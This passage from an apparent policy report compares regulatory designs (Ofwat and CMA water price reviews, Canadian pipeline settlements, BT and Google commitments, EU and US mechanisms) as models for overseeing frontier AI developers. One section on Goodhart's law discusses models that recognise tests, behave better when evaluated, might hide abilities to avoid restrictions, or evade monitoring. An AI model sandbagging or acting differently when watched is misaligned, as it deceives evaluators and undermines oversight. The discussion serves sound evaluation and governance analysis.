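| Number of credentialed assessors | Admit the agreed number but show them little | Let an outside body issue credentials, and count only assessors who can open a listed set of systems |
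| Audit spending as a share of revenue | Relabel its own safety work as auditing, or overpay a friendly auditor | Count only payments to auditors that the government has approved |

METR's account of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests what a day of access should include. OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual safeguards), the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up the tests, and answers to questions about risk. A contract could list these items and count only the days when testers had all of them. It should also let testers report their findings to the government. OpenAI had a legal right to block METR's conclusions about risk if they depended on confidential information, although METR says it did not change any conclusions after OpenAI's review.

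The EU's rules already require a developer to tell the AI Office within two weeks that a model has met the compute threshold, according to WilmerHale. A deadline in hours for incidents would work the same way, but someone would still have to judge whether an event was serious enough to report. The parties can reduce disputes by listing events that always qualify, such as a model gaining access to another company's systems.

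The number of assessors is easy to verify but measures little of their work. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI totals 24 person-months, which doesn't reflect the limits on whom its staff can interview.

Audit spending is probably the weakest of the four. A developer that must spend 0.1% of its revenue on audits would spend $10 million if its revenue were $10 billion. If its revenue tripled, it would have to spend three times as much, even if it had no more models to examine. A company with a dangerous model and few customers would have to spend almost nothing. Spending on computing power would be a better base than revenue, because it rises when a company trains larger models, whether or not it sells them.

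Schuett and colleagues mostly favour principles at first, but accept that regulators could already write some requirements as specific rules. Good candidates are the number of days testers get with a model and the deadline for reporting incidents, but meeting these requirements doesn't make a model safe. A developer could give testers 30 days, report every incident within hours and still release a model that the testers consider dangerous.

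### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to try to influence it. A test score is informative about a model's general ability as long as nobody prepares the model for that test. A developer that wants a high score can train the model on similar tasks, which may raise the score much more than the ability. If a high score brings extra duties, the developer has a reason to make the model look weaker, and running it at a lower reasoning setting could be enough. According to ARC Prize, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting but 17.5% at the low one.

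A model may also distort a test result without its developer intending it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often seemed aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It might also hide an ability if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions, though METR did not report this of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wants developers to make sure that models are not merely getting better at evading monitoring, but says ordinary pre-release tests cannot establish this because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

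Developers cannot easily prepare a model for a secret test, such as the classified benchmark in Trump's June 2026 order, but an arbitrator who is not allowed to see the test cannot check it. The parties could agree in advance on an expert with security clearance who would rerun the test if they disagreed about the result.

### Is a crude number better than none?

A defender of simple thresholds could accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a crude number does little harm if crossing it only starts a review. Ansari supports using compute thresholds in roughly this way, to find models that deserve a closer look, as do Erben and colleagues. The EU's rules leave room to correct mistakes in both directions, because a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk and, as Technology's Legal Edge explains, the Commission can designate models itself.

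This reply is largely convincing. If the clause about 16 hours had opened a review whenever any of METR's three scoring rules gave a figure above that, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been reviewed, and the reviewers might well have agreed with METR that it was not far ahead of other models. The mistake would have taken up a few weeks of experts' time. If the same figure had led directly to a fine or a ban on release, the mistake would have harmed OpenAI far more, and the company would have had good grounds to dispute the scoring.

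A review burdens the developer more if it has to delay the release until the review ends. A threshold that covers hundreds of models would leave reviewers little time for each, while one that covers too few would miss dangerous models. Reviewers therefore need a deadline and the power to examine a model that has not crossed any threshold.

A formula best suits access days, reporting deadlines and the records that a developer must keep. The contract can set a minimum number of assessors, provided it also specifies their access. Training compute and capability scores can start a review but should not determine its result, and incident reports should inform reviewers without setting a penalty. Someone must judge whether a model is dangerous, whether its safeguards are adequate and whether the developer may release it. A contract that leaves those decisions to the developer adds little to a voluntary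 agreement, while one that leaves them to a minister exposes the developer to the kind of pressure that the Pentagon put on Anthropic.

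## Independent review with statutory consultation

An independent reviewer, rather than the developer or ministers, could decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. England and Wales set water prices this way. Every five years the regulator Ofwat decides how much revenue each of 16 regional monopolies can collect from customers. A company that disagrees can have the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which oversees competition across the economy, make the decision again.

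### How a price review works

Ofwat first publishes a draft of its method, setting out what companies' plans should contain and how it will assess them. It takes responses before settling the final version. Publishing the criteria early makes it harder for Ofwat to change one after seeing which companies would fail it.

Each company then submits a business plan stating how much it wants to spend and what it will deliver. The company knows its own pipes better than Ofwat does, so Ofwat compares companies with one another. A statistical model predicts each company's routine costs, and Ofwat expects every company to be as efficient as one three-quarters of the way up the ranking. When the CMA applied the same standard in its provisional decisions on the 2024 review, the required saving for water supply was 5.6%, so a company with predicted costs of £100 million would get £94.4 million before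 other adjustments.

Ofwat assesses improvement projects separately, by comparing similar schemes or examining the plans in detail. It also sets performance targets and a return for investors. Companies return money to customers if they miss a target or fail to deliver a project, and can earn more if they beat their targets.

After assessing the plans, Ofwat publishes a draft decision, consults on it and makes a final decision. A company then has two months to reject the final decision, according to *Ofwat publishes PR24 final determinations*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. If it does, Ofwat must refer the case to the CMA, where an independent panel can reconsider the whole decision, including parts the company liked. The panel has the same statutory duties as Ofwat but can use different methods. It has six months, which Ofwat can extend by up to six more.

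The 2024 review began with a discussion paper in December 2020, according to Ofwat. The draft decision was due on 12 June 2024, but a general election delayed it by a month (Slaughter and May's *Ofwat publishes PR24 Draft Determinations*). The CMA's *Water PR24 price redeterminations* (2025) gives the timetable for the appeals.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Early discussion of the method | December 2020 to July 2022 | 19 months |
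| Draft method to final method | 7 July to 13 December 2022 | 5 months |
| Companies complete their plans | December 2022 to October 2023 | 10 months |
| Ofwat assesses the plans and publishes a draft decision | October 2023 to 11 July 2024 | 9 months |
| Consultation on the draft | 11 July to 28 August 2024 | 7 weeks |
| Ofwat considers responses and makes a final decision | 28 August to 19 December 2024 | 16 weeks |
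| Companies reject the decision and Ofwat refers them to the CMA | 19 December 2024 to 18 March 2025 | 3 months |
| The CMA decides again | 18 March 2025 to 10 March 2026 | Nearly 12 months |

The process took five years and three months from the first paper to the last ruling, slightly longer than the period for which it set prices. That period began in April 2025, and the companies that appealed did not learn their final revenue until almost a year later.

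### What the companies asked for and got

The water companies originally asked to spend £104 billion over five years, and Ofwat's draft allowed £88 billion (Loveday, 2024, *The Water Report's summary of key points from the PR24 Draft Determinations*). The companies then raised their request to £112 billion. Ofwat's final decision allowed £104 billion (The Water Report, 2024, *Initial summary of key points from the PR24 Final Determinations*). Ofwat could say it had cut the latest request by 7%, but the companies got almost exactly what they had first asked for.

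Bills moved in the same direction. Companies that supply both water and sewerage wanted bills to rise by an average of 44%, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Ofwat proposed 21% in its draft and settled on 36%, about two-thirds of the way from its draft to the companies' figure. Some of the change reflected higher energy and financing costs. Consultation changed this decision far more than it changed Hong Kong's 2017 electricity contracts, but the change favoured the companies, which had the most money at stake and the most information.

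Six companies still rejected the result. Thames Water, which was in financial difficulty, put its appeal on hold, and the other five went to the CMA. They asked for £2.7 billion more revenue than the £26.6 billion Ofwat had allowed them. The CMA's *Final Determinations* (2026) gave them £463 million of that, or 17%.

| Company | Extra revenue sought | Change the CMA made | Average yearly bill under Ofwat's updated decision | Average yearly bill under the CMA's decision |
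|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglian | £918m | +£150m | £592 | £602 |
| Northumbrian | £290m | −£9m | £488 | £488 |
| South East | £282m | +£62m | £274 | £284 |
| Southern | £949m | +£155m | £626 | £641 |
| Wessex | £243m | +£106m | £594 | £614 |

More than half of the extra revenue came from raising the investors' return from 4.03% to 4.20%, mainly because interest rates had risen since Ofwat's decision. The CMA was much less generous about costs. It cut the allowance for routine spending by £32 million overall and added £289 million for improvements, which customers will pay for over several review periods. When it accepted a project but doubted the cost, it cut the company's figure by 10% to 30%. It put six further schemes through a process that can release money later, once the companies know what the work will cost.

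LBC's *Five water firms to hike customer bills by less than they wanted* reported that Water UK, the companies' trade association, called the ruling further evidence that the regulatory system had failed. This overstates what the CMA found, since the CMA rejected 83% of the claims and much of what it allowed reflected events after Ofwat's decision. The CMA's *Final decision on disputed price controls for 5 water companies* shows that financing costs also explain most of the difference between the provisional award of £556 million in October 2025 and the final one. A formula linking the return to interest rates could have made much of that adjustment without an appeal.

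The CMA warned companies that an appeal is not a "one-way bet", because it can also lower their revenue. But Northumbrian, the only company to lose any, lost just 0.2%, so the warning may do little to deter future appellants. Ofwat's *Expenditure allowances* (2025) points out that the five companies had increased their spending requests by more than £1 billion by the time they appealed. Anglian sought almost 10% more revenue even though Ofwat had cut its spending request by only 2%. Ofwat's *Overview of our response to the statements of case* suggested a cut-off date for new evidence, which would give companies a reason to present their whole case during the first review, when the regulator has more time to check it.

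Companies can appeal but customers cannot, so a regulator that fears an appeal has more reason to be generous to companies than strict with them. The Consumer Council for Water, which represents customers, could give evidence to the CMA, as more than 50 other third parties did. It wants customers to have the same right as companies to challenge price increases (CCW's *CMA appeals*).

New South Wales uses a similar review but has no equivalent of the CMA. Its Independent Pricing and Regulatory Tribunal, set up under a 1992 law, sets maximum prices for the state-owned company Sydney Water. The tribunal considers the company's proposal, publishes a draft, takes written responses, holds a public hearing and then decides. A court can check whether the tribunal acted lawfully but does not recalculate the price. The decision is therefore final sooner, but a serious misjudgement that is still lawful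 may last until the next review. Sydney Water can charge less than the maximum if the state treasurer agrees, but ministers cannot tell the tribunal what to decide. This independence matters because the government, as owner, earns more revenue when prices are high but can also gain votes by keeping them low.

### Why the government plans to replace Ofwat

Ofwat follows an orderly procedure, but the companies it regulates have performed badly. In April 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, published *Regulators have failed to deliver a trusted and resilient water sector*. Ofwat shares regulation of the sector with the Environment Agency, which protects rivers, and a drinking water inspectorate.

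The Independent Water Commission, which the government had asked to review the water sector, found in its 2025 interim report that short-term pressures had too often shaped policy. It wanted a consistent long-term plan, partly to avoid sudden bill increases like those in the 2024 review. In its final report that July, the Commission called for a fundamental "reset" to restore public confidence and attract investment, and made 88 recommendations on planning, regulation, company ownership and the condition of infrastructure.

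The CMA also found that companies were arguing for more money to maintain their pipes and treatment works when nobody had robust evidence of their condition. If regulators can go decades without knowing the state of a water network, an AI regulator should expect its first reviews to miss important things about models that change every few months.

A government white paper of January 2026 sets out the plan to abolish Ofwat. A single regulator for England would take over its work, along with the water functions of the Environment Agency, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the conservation body Natural England. Teams with detailed knowledge of each company would oversee it and decide its funding, much as dedicated Federal Reserve staff supervise large banks. The government also wants to replace the CMA's complete redeterminations with appeals, which would presumably examine only the decisions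 in dispute.

Ofwat was still operating in late 2026, and on 3 December it announced new price caps for business customers (The News International, *UK business water bills set to rise from April 2027*, 2026). A month earlier, Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee had called for the new framework to be in place by 2030 (*Reforming the water sector*, 2026). The committee noted that ministers might seek powers to amend the primary legislation themselves to move faster, and it wanted narrow limits on any such powers. If ministers could rewrite a regulator's duties, they would have less need to direct its decisions.

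### Testing a reviewer's independence

A body is independent if nobody with an interest in a decision can punish it for deciding against them. Four conditions help secure this. The table applies them to the US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Condition | What would meet it | The US testing centre in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
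| Appointment | Qualified people serve fixed terms that do not all end when the government changes | It has no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute is filling in |
| Removal | A member loses the post only for a reason stated in law, such as misconduct | One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months |
| Funding | A levy or multi-year budget that officials cannot cut in response to a finding | It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget |
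| Duty to give reasons | The body publishes its decisions, its evidence and its answers to objections | It has stopped publishing its assessments |

Ofwat comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Ministers appoint its board but can remove a member only for incapacity or misbehaviour, and water companies fund Ofwat through licence fees. Ofwat must take into account the government's published statement of priorities, but the government cannot set a company's prices.

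Most of the facts about the testing centre come from the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published on 8 November 2026. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. But an informal reporting line leaves no public record of what the White House asked for, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

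Other signs of political control do not depend on those two sources. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June the administration told the centre to stop publishing assessments while officials carried out the president's new executive order. The administration also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre's director, who had worked at Anthropic, left in April, and some officials believed that the White House's quarrel with that company was the reason. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that a year earlier the commerce secretary had renamed and redirected the centre simply by announcing the change.

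The centre fails all four tests, but it was not designed as a regulator. It tests models and makes no binding decisions. Associated Press compares it with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which is also part of the executive but publishes its results. For a body that only tests products, publication may matter more than who appoints the director, because it lets other experts check the results. The centre would need much stronger protection before it could decide which models a company may release.

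### Versions for AI developers

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of frontier developers. California's legislature has passed two bills that would help create a profession of auditors. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence and transparency. Both were on their way to the governor on 9 September 2026, when OpenAI endorsed them in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Audits required by statute are harder for a developer to drop than those it promised in the White House accord.

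A developer can weaken an audit against its own safety framework by rewriting the framework. To address this, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework. The standards would apply to developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Their frameworks would have to address five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and state when the developer would stop development or deployment.

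Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and judge whether the framework is adequate. Accredited private firms could eventually help check compliance, but ARI would never delegate the judgment about adequacy. The regulator would update the minimum standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' own practices, government tests and outside research.

Like Ofwat's, ARI's cycle uses the better companies' performance to set the standard for the rest, but this works less well with only a few developers. Among 16 water companies, one firm's improvement moves the benchmark only slightly. If one of four developers demonstrates a costly new safeguard, it could soon become compulsory for all of them. A developer that wanted its rivals to bear the same cost might welcome that, but one that expected them to get exemptions would have a reason not to disclose the safeguard.

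Under ARI's blueprint, if the regulator and a developer dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, work on the model stops until they resolve it. Under Hong Kong's electricity contracts, by contrast, the company can raise its basic tariff to as much as 5% above forecast while the two sides argue. ARI's rule is safer when the danger is real, but it gives officials great leverage over a developer that is losing revenue every week. The regulator would need a deadline for settling disputes, or it could block a model just by continuing to disagree.

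Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private bodies a larger role. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry lacks the democratic authority to decide which risks society should accept. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to develop better methods of oversight. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate, though he and Hadfield first proposed the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

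*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that chose to meet a private body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. This should appeal to developers that fear such lawsuits, but those that think them unlikely could stay out.

In both proposals, companies could shop around for the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to audit the private regulators' results, and Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Auditing results works well for common events such as fraudulent bank transactions, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a good regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% and a poor one allows 2%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 97.5% under the good regulator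 and 90% under the poor one. A government that looked only at outcomes would probably renew both licences.

ARI's more practical remedy is to have two accredited firms examine each kind of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. The government would still do a share of all examinations itself, so that it could recognise poor work. Until there are enough accredited firms, ARI wants the government to do all of them.

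### Can a review keep up?

Speed is the most obvious difficulty. The lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, has changed hands about every seven weeks, which is as long as Ofwat took just to consult on its draft decision. At that rate, the lead would change about seven times during a year-long appeal and 37 times during a five-year price period.

But an AI review could set the tests a developer must run, the access examiners get and what happens when they find a danger, without approving each model separately. These rules should last longer than any one model, and a regulator could revise them every year. The cycle would take 16 weeks if the regulator allowed four weeks each for the developer's plan, the draft decision, responses and the final decision. Ofwat spent most of its review developing a method and assessing 16 large investment plans. An AI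 regulator with only a few companies to review could save much of that time once it had a workable method.

ARI proposes emergency orders for dangers that cannot wait. If a model were breaking into hospital computers, for example, officials could order the developer to stop using it immediately. The order would lapse after three days unless officials had asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The proposal is a large improvement on the informal restrictions of summer 2026, which had no published criteria. Emergency orders would not cover a serious danger that is still months away, so the ordinary review would have to be quick enough to deal with it.

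### Secret evidence, scarce experts and capture

Consultation depends on publishing the evidence, and some evidence about AI is dangerous to publish. A report explaining how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help someone else do the same. The usual answer is for the regulator to publish its decision and general reasons, and put the details in a confidential annex that only the developer, the court and experts with security clearance can see. Water regulators do something similar with commercial secrets, and the CMA published versions of the companies' submissions without the sensitive parts.

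An annex weakens consultation, because rivals and the public cannot answer evidence they have not seen. Officials may also put embarrassing material in it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter needing discretion and secrecy. Halting all of the testing centre's publications goes well beyond protecting dangerous details. The law should therefore make publication the default, require a reason for each omission and let a judge check those reasons in private.

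A regulator also needs people who understand frontier models, but developers can pay them far more. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of national laboratories, and expects the government to run short of examiners before it runs short of skill. An annual levy of $20 million on each of six developers would help by raising $120 million, 12 times the testing centre's current budget. More funding would not be enough, however, because some of the necessary testing methods have not been invented. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world, even for tasks as simple as booking a flight. Hadfield and Clark think private regulators are more likely than public ones to develop the necessary technology.

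Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent. Staff need to work closely with developers and may hope to join them later. Developers also have the most to say in any consultation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for the testing centre to become the main federal institution for AI safety. The advice may be sincere and useful, but a company that helps choose its regulator will probably prefer one it already works well with.

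Rival developers can provide a partial check on one another. During the water appeals, each company could comment on the others' submissions, and an AI developer is well placed to notice when a competitor's safety claims are implausible. But the developers might all side against the public, for example by opposing a costly test. Someone should therefore have the money and the legal right to argue the public's side, including a right to appeal, which water customers lack.

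## Settlements negotiated under a statute

A company negotiating a settlement knows that if the talks fail, the authority that approves it can use its legal powers to impose its own terms or begin a process that may lead to imposed terms. The White House accord and the testing agreements with CAISI have no such fallback.

In Canada, pipeline companies bargain with their customers and a regulator approves the result. In the British cases of BT and Google, each company bargained with the authority itself, which agreed not to pursue an investigation. An authority that bargains this way has to approve a deal it helped to write.

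### How the fallback shapes the bargain

Suppose a pipeline company and its customers are negotiating how much revenue it can collect next year. Both expect the regulator to allow $100 million after a hearing, which would cost each side $2 million. The company will therefore accept no less than $98 million, and the customers will pay no more than $102 million. If a change in the law leads both to expect $90 million instead, any settlement will fall between $88 million and $92 million, and the customers will pay less without having bargained any harder.

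A settlement can also include terms a hearing could not order. Suppose the company could repair faults faster at a cost of $2 million, and customers value the faster repairs at $5 million. Adding them to the original deal raises the company's minimum to $100 million and the customers' maximum to $107 million, so the two sides have $7 million to divide rather than $4 million.

Talks fail when the two sides make very different predictions about the result of a hearing. If the company expects $106 million from a hearing and the customers expect $94 million, the company will refuse anything below $104 million and the customers will offer at most $96 million. A regulator can therefore encourage settlements by making its own decisions predictable.

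### Pipelines in Canada

*Negotiated Settlements and the National Energy Board in Canada* (Doucet and Littlechild, 2009) covers eight large oil and gas pipelines. The Board, an independent federal regulator, traditionally set the tolls they charged after hearings that resembled trials. From the mid-1990s, settlements replaced hearings for all the oil pipelines and most of the gas pipelines.

| | Oil, hearings 1985–94 | Oil, settlements 1995–2008 | Gas, hearings 1985–94 | Gas, settlements 1995–2008 |
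|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10 | 8 | 23 | 21 |
| Average length of the terms | 2.7 years | 6.9 years | 1.3 years | 3.1 years |
| Average time the Board took | 8.0 months | 2.8 months | 7.4 months | 4.7 months |
| Board's time per year of terms | 3.0 months | 0.4 months | 5.7 months | 1.6 months |

The Board spent far less time on each year of tolls, but settlements may not be the only reason. The study compares one decade with the next, and the Board's hearings on other subjects also became shorter and rarer, for reasons the study does not examine. The figures also leave out the time companies and customers spent negotiating. One 15-year settlement raises the average length of gas settlements, which would otherwise be about 2.5 years.

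The Board had to change how it reviewed settlements before they became common. In 1985 the gas pipeline company TQM agreed on a package with several customers, who told the Board that the parts were inseparable. The Board examined each part anyway and cut the agreed return on equity from 15.5% to 14.75%. It made a similar cut to another pipeline company's settlement the next year. Companies concluded that a settlement could only cost them money, because the Board might remove what they had gained and keep what they had conceded.

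Two decisions in 1994 changed this. The Board announced that it would normally approve unopposed settlements without a hearing, and it soon added that it would accept or reject each settlement as a whole. It also adopted a formula that set the return on equity for all the pipelines each year. The formula resolved the most contentious question in advance and gave companies a minimum return they could count on, so the parties could concentrate on improvements that would benefit both sides.

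TransCanada, the largest gas pipeline, repeatedly asked for a higher return than the fallback formula allowed, so its tolls for 2003 and 2004 went back to hearings. It reached settlements again once that dispute was over.

The parties agreed on terms that the Board could not or would not have ordered. By 1997 all six major pipelines then under active regulation had four- or five-year agreements that rewarded them for cutting costs, typically by splitting the savings equally with customers. Westcoast, a gas company facing new competitors, went further. It let customers choose tolls fixed for one, three or five years, and in 1998 it agreed to negotiate individual contracts for gathering and processing gas. In return, Westcoast accepted the loss from any idle gathering or processing plants, which the remaining customers would usually have paid for under traditional regulation.

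These agreements could be detailed. Enbridge's oil pipeline settlement for 2005 to 2009 came with about 250 pages of documents, including 69 on measures and levels of service. The Board received it on 19 December 2005 and invited comments four days later. It got none, and approved the settlement on 27 January 2006 in a two-page reply with a schedule.

Such light supervision is reasonable only if the negotiators can protect everyone affected. Pipeline customers are oil and gas producers, refineries and distributors, which know the business and have a lot of money at stake. Even so, in a survey by the Board, they rated their satisfaction with their current settlement or toll at an average of only 3.29 out of 5. Households did not take part in the negotiations, but Doucet and Littlechild suggest that competition further down the supply chain may have protected them.

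An AI developer's customers would be much worse at protecting safety. They mostly want a better model soon, and the people whom a cyberattack or an engineered disease would harm may never have used the model. A settlement between a developer and its customers would leave those people out, so someone would have to bargain for them. In Florida electricity cases, an Office of Public Counsel does this for households and other small consumers.

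### BT and Openreach

BT owned the lines that connected most British homes and businesses to the telephone network. Its rivals had to use those lines to compete with BT for customers. In 2005 the communications regulator Ofcom suspected that BT was using its position to restrict competition. Ofcom could refer the matter to the Competition Commission, which had the power to break BT up.

BT offered legally binding undertakings instead. Ofcom's *Notice under Section 155(1) of the Enterprise Act 2002* (2005) gave the public six weeks to respond. According to its *Final statements on the Strategic Review of Telecommunications* (2005), Ofcom received about forty responses. Most favoured accepting the offer, though many wanted changes. A few preferred breaking up the company, which Ofcom considered disproportionate. Ofcom accepted revised undertakings on 22 September.

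BT had to put the local network in a separate division, soon named Openreach, and supply important products to rivals on the same terms as to its own retail business. Responses to the consultation led to tighter rules inside BT. For example, Openreach staff could not pass rivals' confidential information to BT's other divisions or try to influence those divisions' commercial policy. A new Equality of Access Board checked whether BT was treating rivals equally and heard their complaints, and Ofcom could investigate if this failed. For twelve months Ofcom could not refer the same issues to the Competition Commission unless BT broke its undertakings.

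According to a later BT document, BT and Ofcom agreed 24 minor variations to the undertakings, the last in June 2014. Their main weakness was that Openreach remained a division of BT. In February 2016 Ofcom concluded that the arrangement had not sufficiently removed BT's ability to discriminate against rivals.

Ofcom's *Notice of release of undertakings given by British Telecommunications plc* recounts what happened next. In July BT proposed changes to how it governed Openreach, but Ofcom found them inadequate. On 29 November Ofcom announced that it would move to require legal separation. Just over three months later, BT offered to make Openreach a distinct company within the BT group, with its own staff and management. BT transferred the staff on 1 October 2018, and Ofcom released it from the 2005 undertakings at the end of that month.

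The settlement lasted 13 years, but for some of that time BT could still favour itself. This improved only after Ofcom threatened to use its powers again. An authority that accepts a settlement therefore needs to keep the staff and evidence to carry out such a threat, perhaps a decade later.

The replacement also relies more on goodwill. Ofcom described BT's new commitments as voluntary and, in its 2017 decision, expected them to work "subject to the continued commitment of BT and Openreach to the new model". But legal separation is harder to reverse than an internal rule, so BT's structure now provides some of the constraint that the undertakings did.

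### Google's browser commitments

Google's case is closer to that of AI developers, because the CMA had to oversee a product that Google was still designing. Third-party cookies let advertisers follow people from one website to another. Google planned to remove them from its Chrome browser and replace them with its own tools, known as the Privacy Sandbox. Rival advertising businesses depended on these cookies, while Google had other ways to track users. In January 2021 the CMA began investigating whether Google would abuse its market position by carrying out the plan.

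The CMA consulted twice on commitments offered by Google before accepting a third version. The consultations led to more transparent testing, stronger compliance provisions and a longer term. The CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) set that term at six years from 11 February 2022. In exchange for the commitments, the CMA closed its investigation without deciding whether Google had broken the law.

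The commitments, as published by Google (2022), mainly set out a procedure:

- Google would involve the CMA in designing tests of its new tools, share the results and publish the important ones.
- If the CMA raised a concern in writing and the two could not resolve it within 20 working days, the CMA could consider resuming its investigation.
- Google would give at least 60 days' notice before removing the cookies, and the CMA could extend this to 120 days.
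- Google would not design the tools to favour its own advertising business.

The CMA could reopen the case if circumstances changed materially, if it reasonably suspected a breach or if Google had given it misleading information. It could also ask a court to enforce the commitments. With the CMA's approval, Google appointed ING Bank to monitor how Google used data and treated rivals, and a technical firm later joined to help the bank understand the data flows. The CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes* lists regular public reports on Google's compliance.

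In July 2024 Google changed its plan and said it would let users choose whether to keep the cookies. The CMA replied that its concerns remained and that the commitments would need updating. In April 2025 Google dropped that idea too and left the cookies in place, and in May it asked the CMA to release it from the commitments.

All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation opposed releasing Google from its commitments. Some pointed out that Google still had a commercial reason to remove the cookies and had not promised to keep them. But the CMA released Google on 17 October 2025, three years and eight months into the six-year term (CMA, 2025). It reasoned that its concerns had depended on Google's plan to remove the cookies, that there was no evidence of a new plan, and that keeping the commitments would burden everyone for no material benefit. If Google changed course, the CMA could investigate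 again.

The commitments did fairly well by the standard of durability used for other agreements. Rivals kept the cookies they needed, and the Movement for an Open Web, which had complained about Google in 2020, called the release a victory, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*. It is less clear how much of this was due to the commitments, because Google may have had other reasons for abandoning its plan.

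The respondents were right that a new investigation would be slower than the old commitments. The first investigation took 13 months to produce binding terms, although the CMA can impose temporary measures in urgent cases. The CMA could have tried to keep only the duty to give 60 days' notice, which would have been a small burden on Google while it had no plan to remove the cookies. If a developer shelves a dangerous project, an AI settlement should likewise keep only the notice duty, since the developer could restart the work once the authority has moved on to other cases.

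Joint testing, a notice period and a deadline for resolving concerns would suit an agreement about a new model. But an AI developer would resist a 60-day delay much more strongly than Google did, unless its rivals faced the same delay.

### Three versions for AI

Governments already have some powers to reach such settlements with AI developers. The table covers one of these powers in the EU and two in the United States.

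| | Article 93 of the EU's AI Act | Attorneys general and OpenAI, October 2025 | Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback if talks fail | The European Commission can request measures, including a model's withdrawal, and fine a provider that does not comply | A lawsuit to protect charitable assets | Existing state law applies in full |
| Who is consulted | The provider; the article requires no public consultation | OpenAI; outside groups could only write in | The company and the state agencies concerned |
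| Who monitors | The Commission's AI Office | A safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent, with the attorneys general watching from outside | Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, using the company's reports |
| How the terms change | The article does not set out a procedure | OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes | By a new agreement; the 2024 law allows 12 months and one extension |

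Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting measures. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. A developer that fails to comply with a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to use them.

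A developer will offer less if it thinks the Commission is unlikely to act, so even a strong power produces weak settlements when officials rarely use it. Suppose the measures the Commission could request would cost a developer €400 million, and the developer sees a one-in-four chance that the Commission would request them. The developer would then accept commitments costing up to €100 million and refuse anything more expensive.

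Article 93 also omits much of what made Google's commitments workable. It does not set a term, require an outside monitor or specify when the Commission can reopen a case. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lists grounds for reopening that closely match the CMA's. Because Article 93 has no such list, a developer could argue that the declaration still protects it after its model has changed. The Commission should write grounds for reopening into each decision, along with a duty to report new capabilities.

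The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had a different kind of leverage over the company because they have a duty to protect charitable assets. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its plan to reorganise its commercial arm affected such assets. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

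The Delaware terms let the non-profit appoint and remove the commercial company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety and security committee of the non-profit can require changes to a model or stop its release. None of the voluntary testing agreements is known to give anyone that power.

But the people who hold it belong to OpenAI's own organisation. The terms require only two of the non-profit's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the commercial company's board, so most directors can serve on both. The officials were also in their strongest position before the reorganisation, when an objection could have delayed it. Undoing it now would disrupt investors and employees, which makes a later threat to sue less convincing. This route also depends on OpenAI's history as a charity,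 because a developer that was never one would have no charitable assets to protect.

In Utah, the company asks for relief from rules that already apply to it. A 2024 law lets the state's AI office agree to lower a company's fines, or to give it time to correct a violation before any penalty, while the company tests a product under agreed limits. The company must report incidents that harm consumers. The office made its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers. The agreement gave ElizaChat 30 days to correct a violation.

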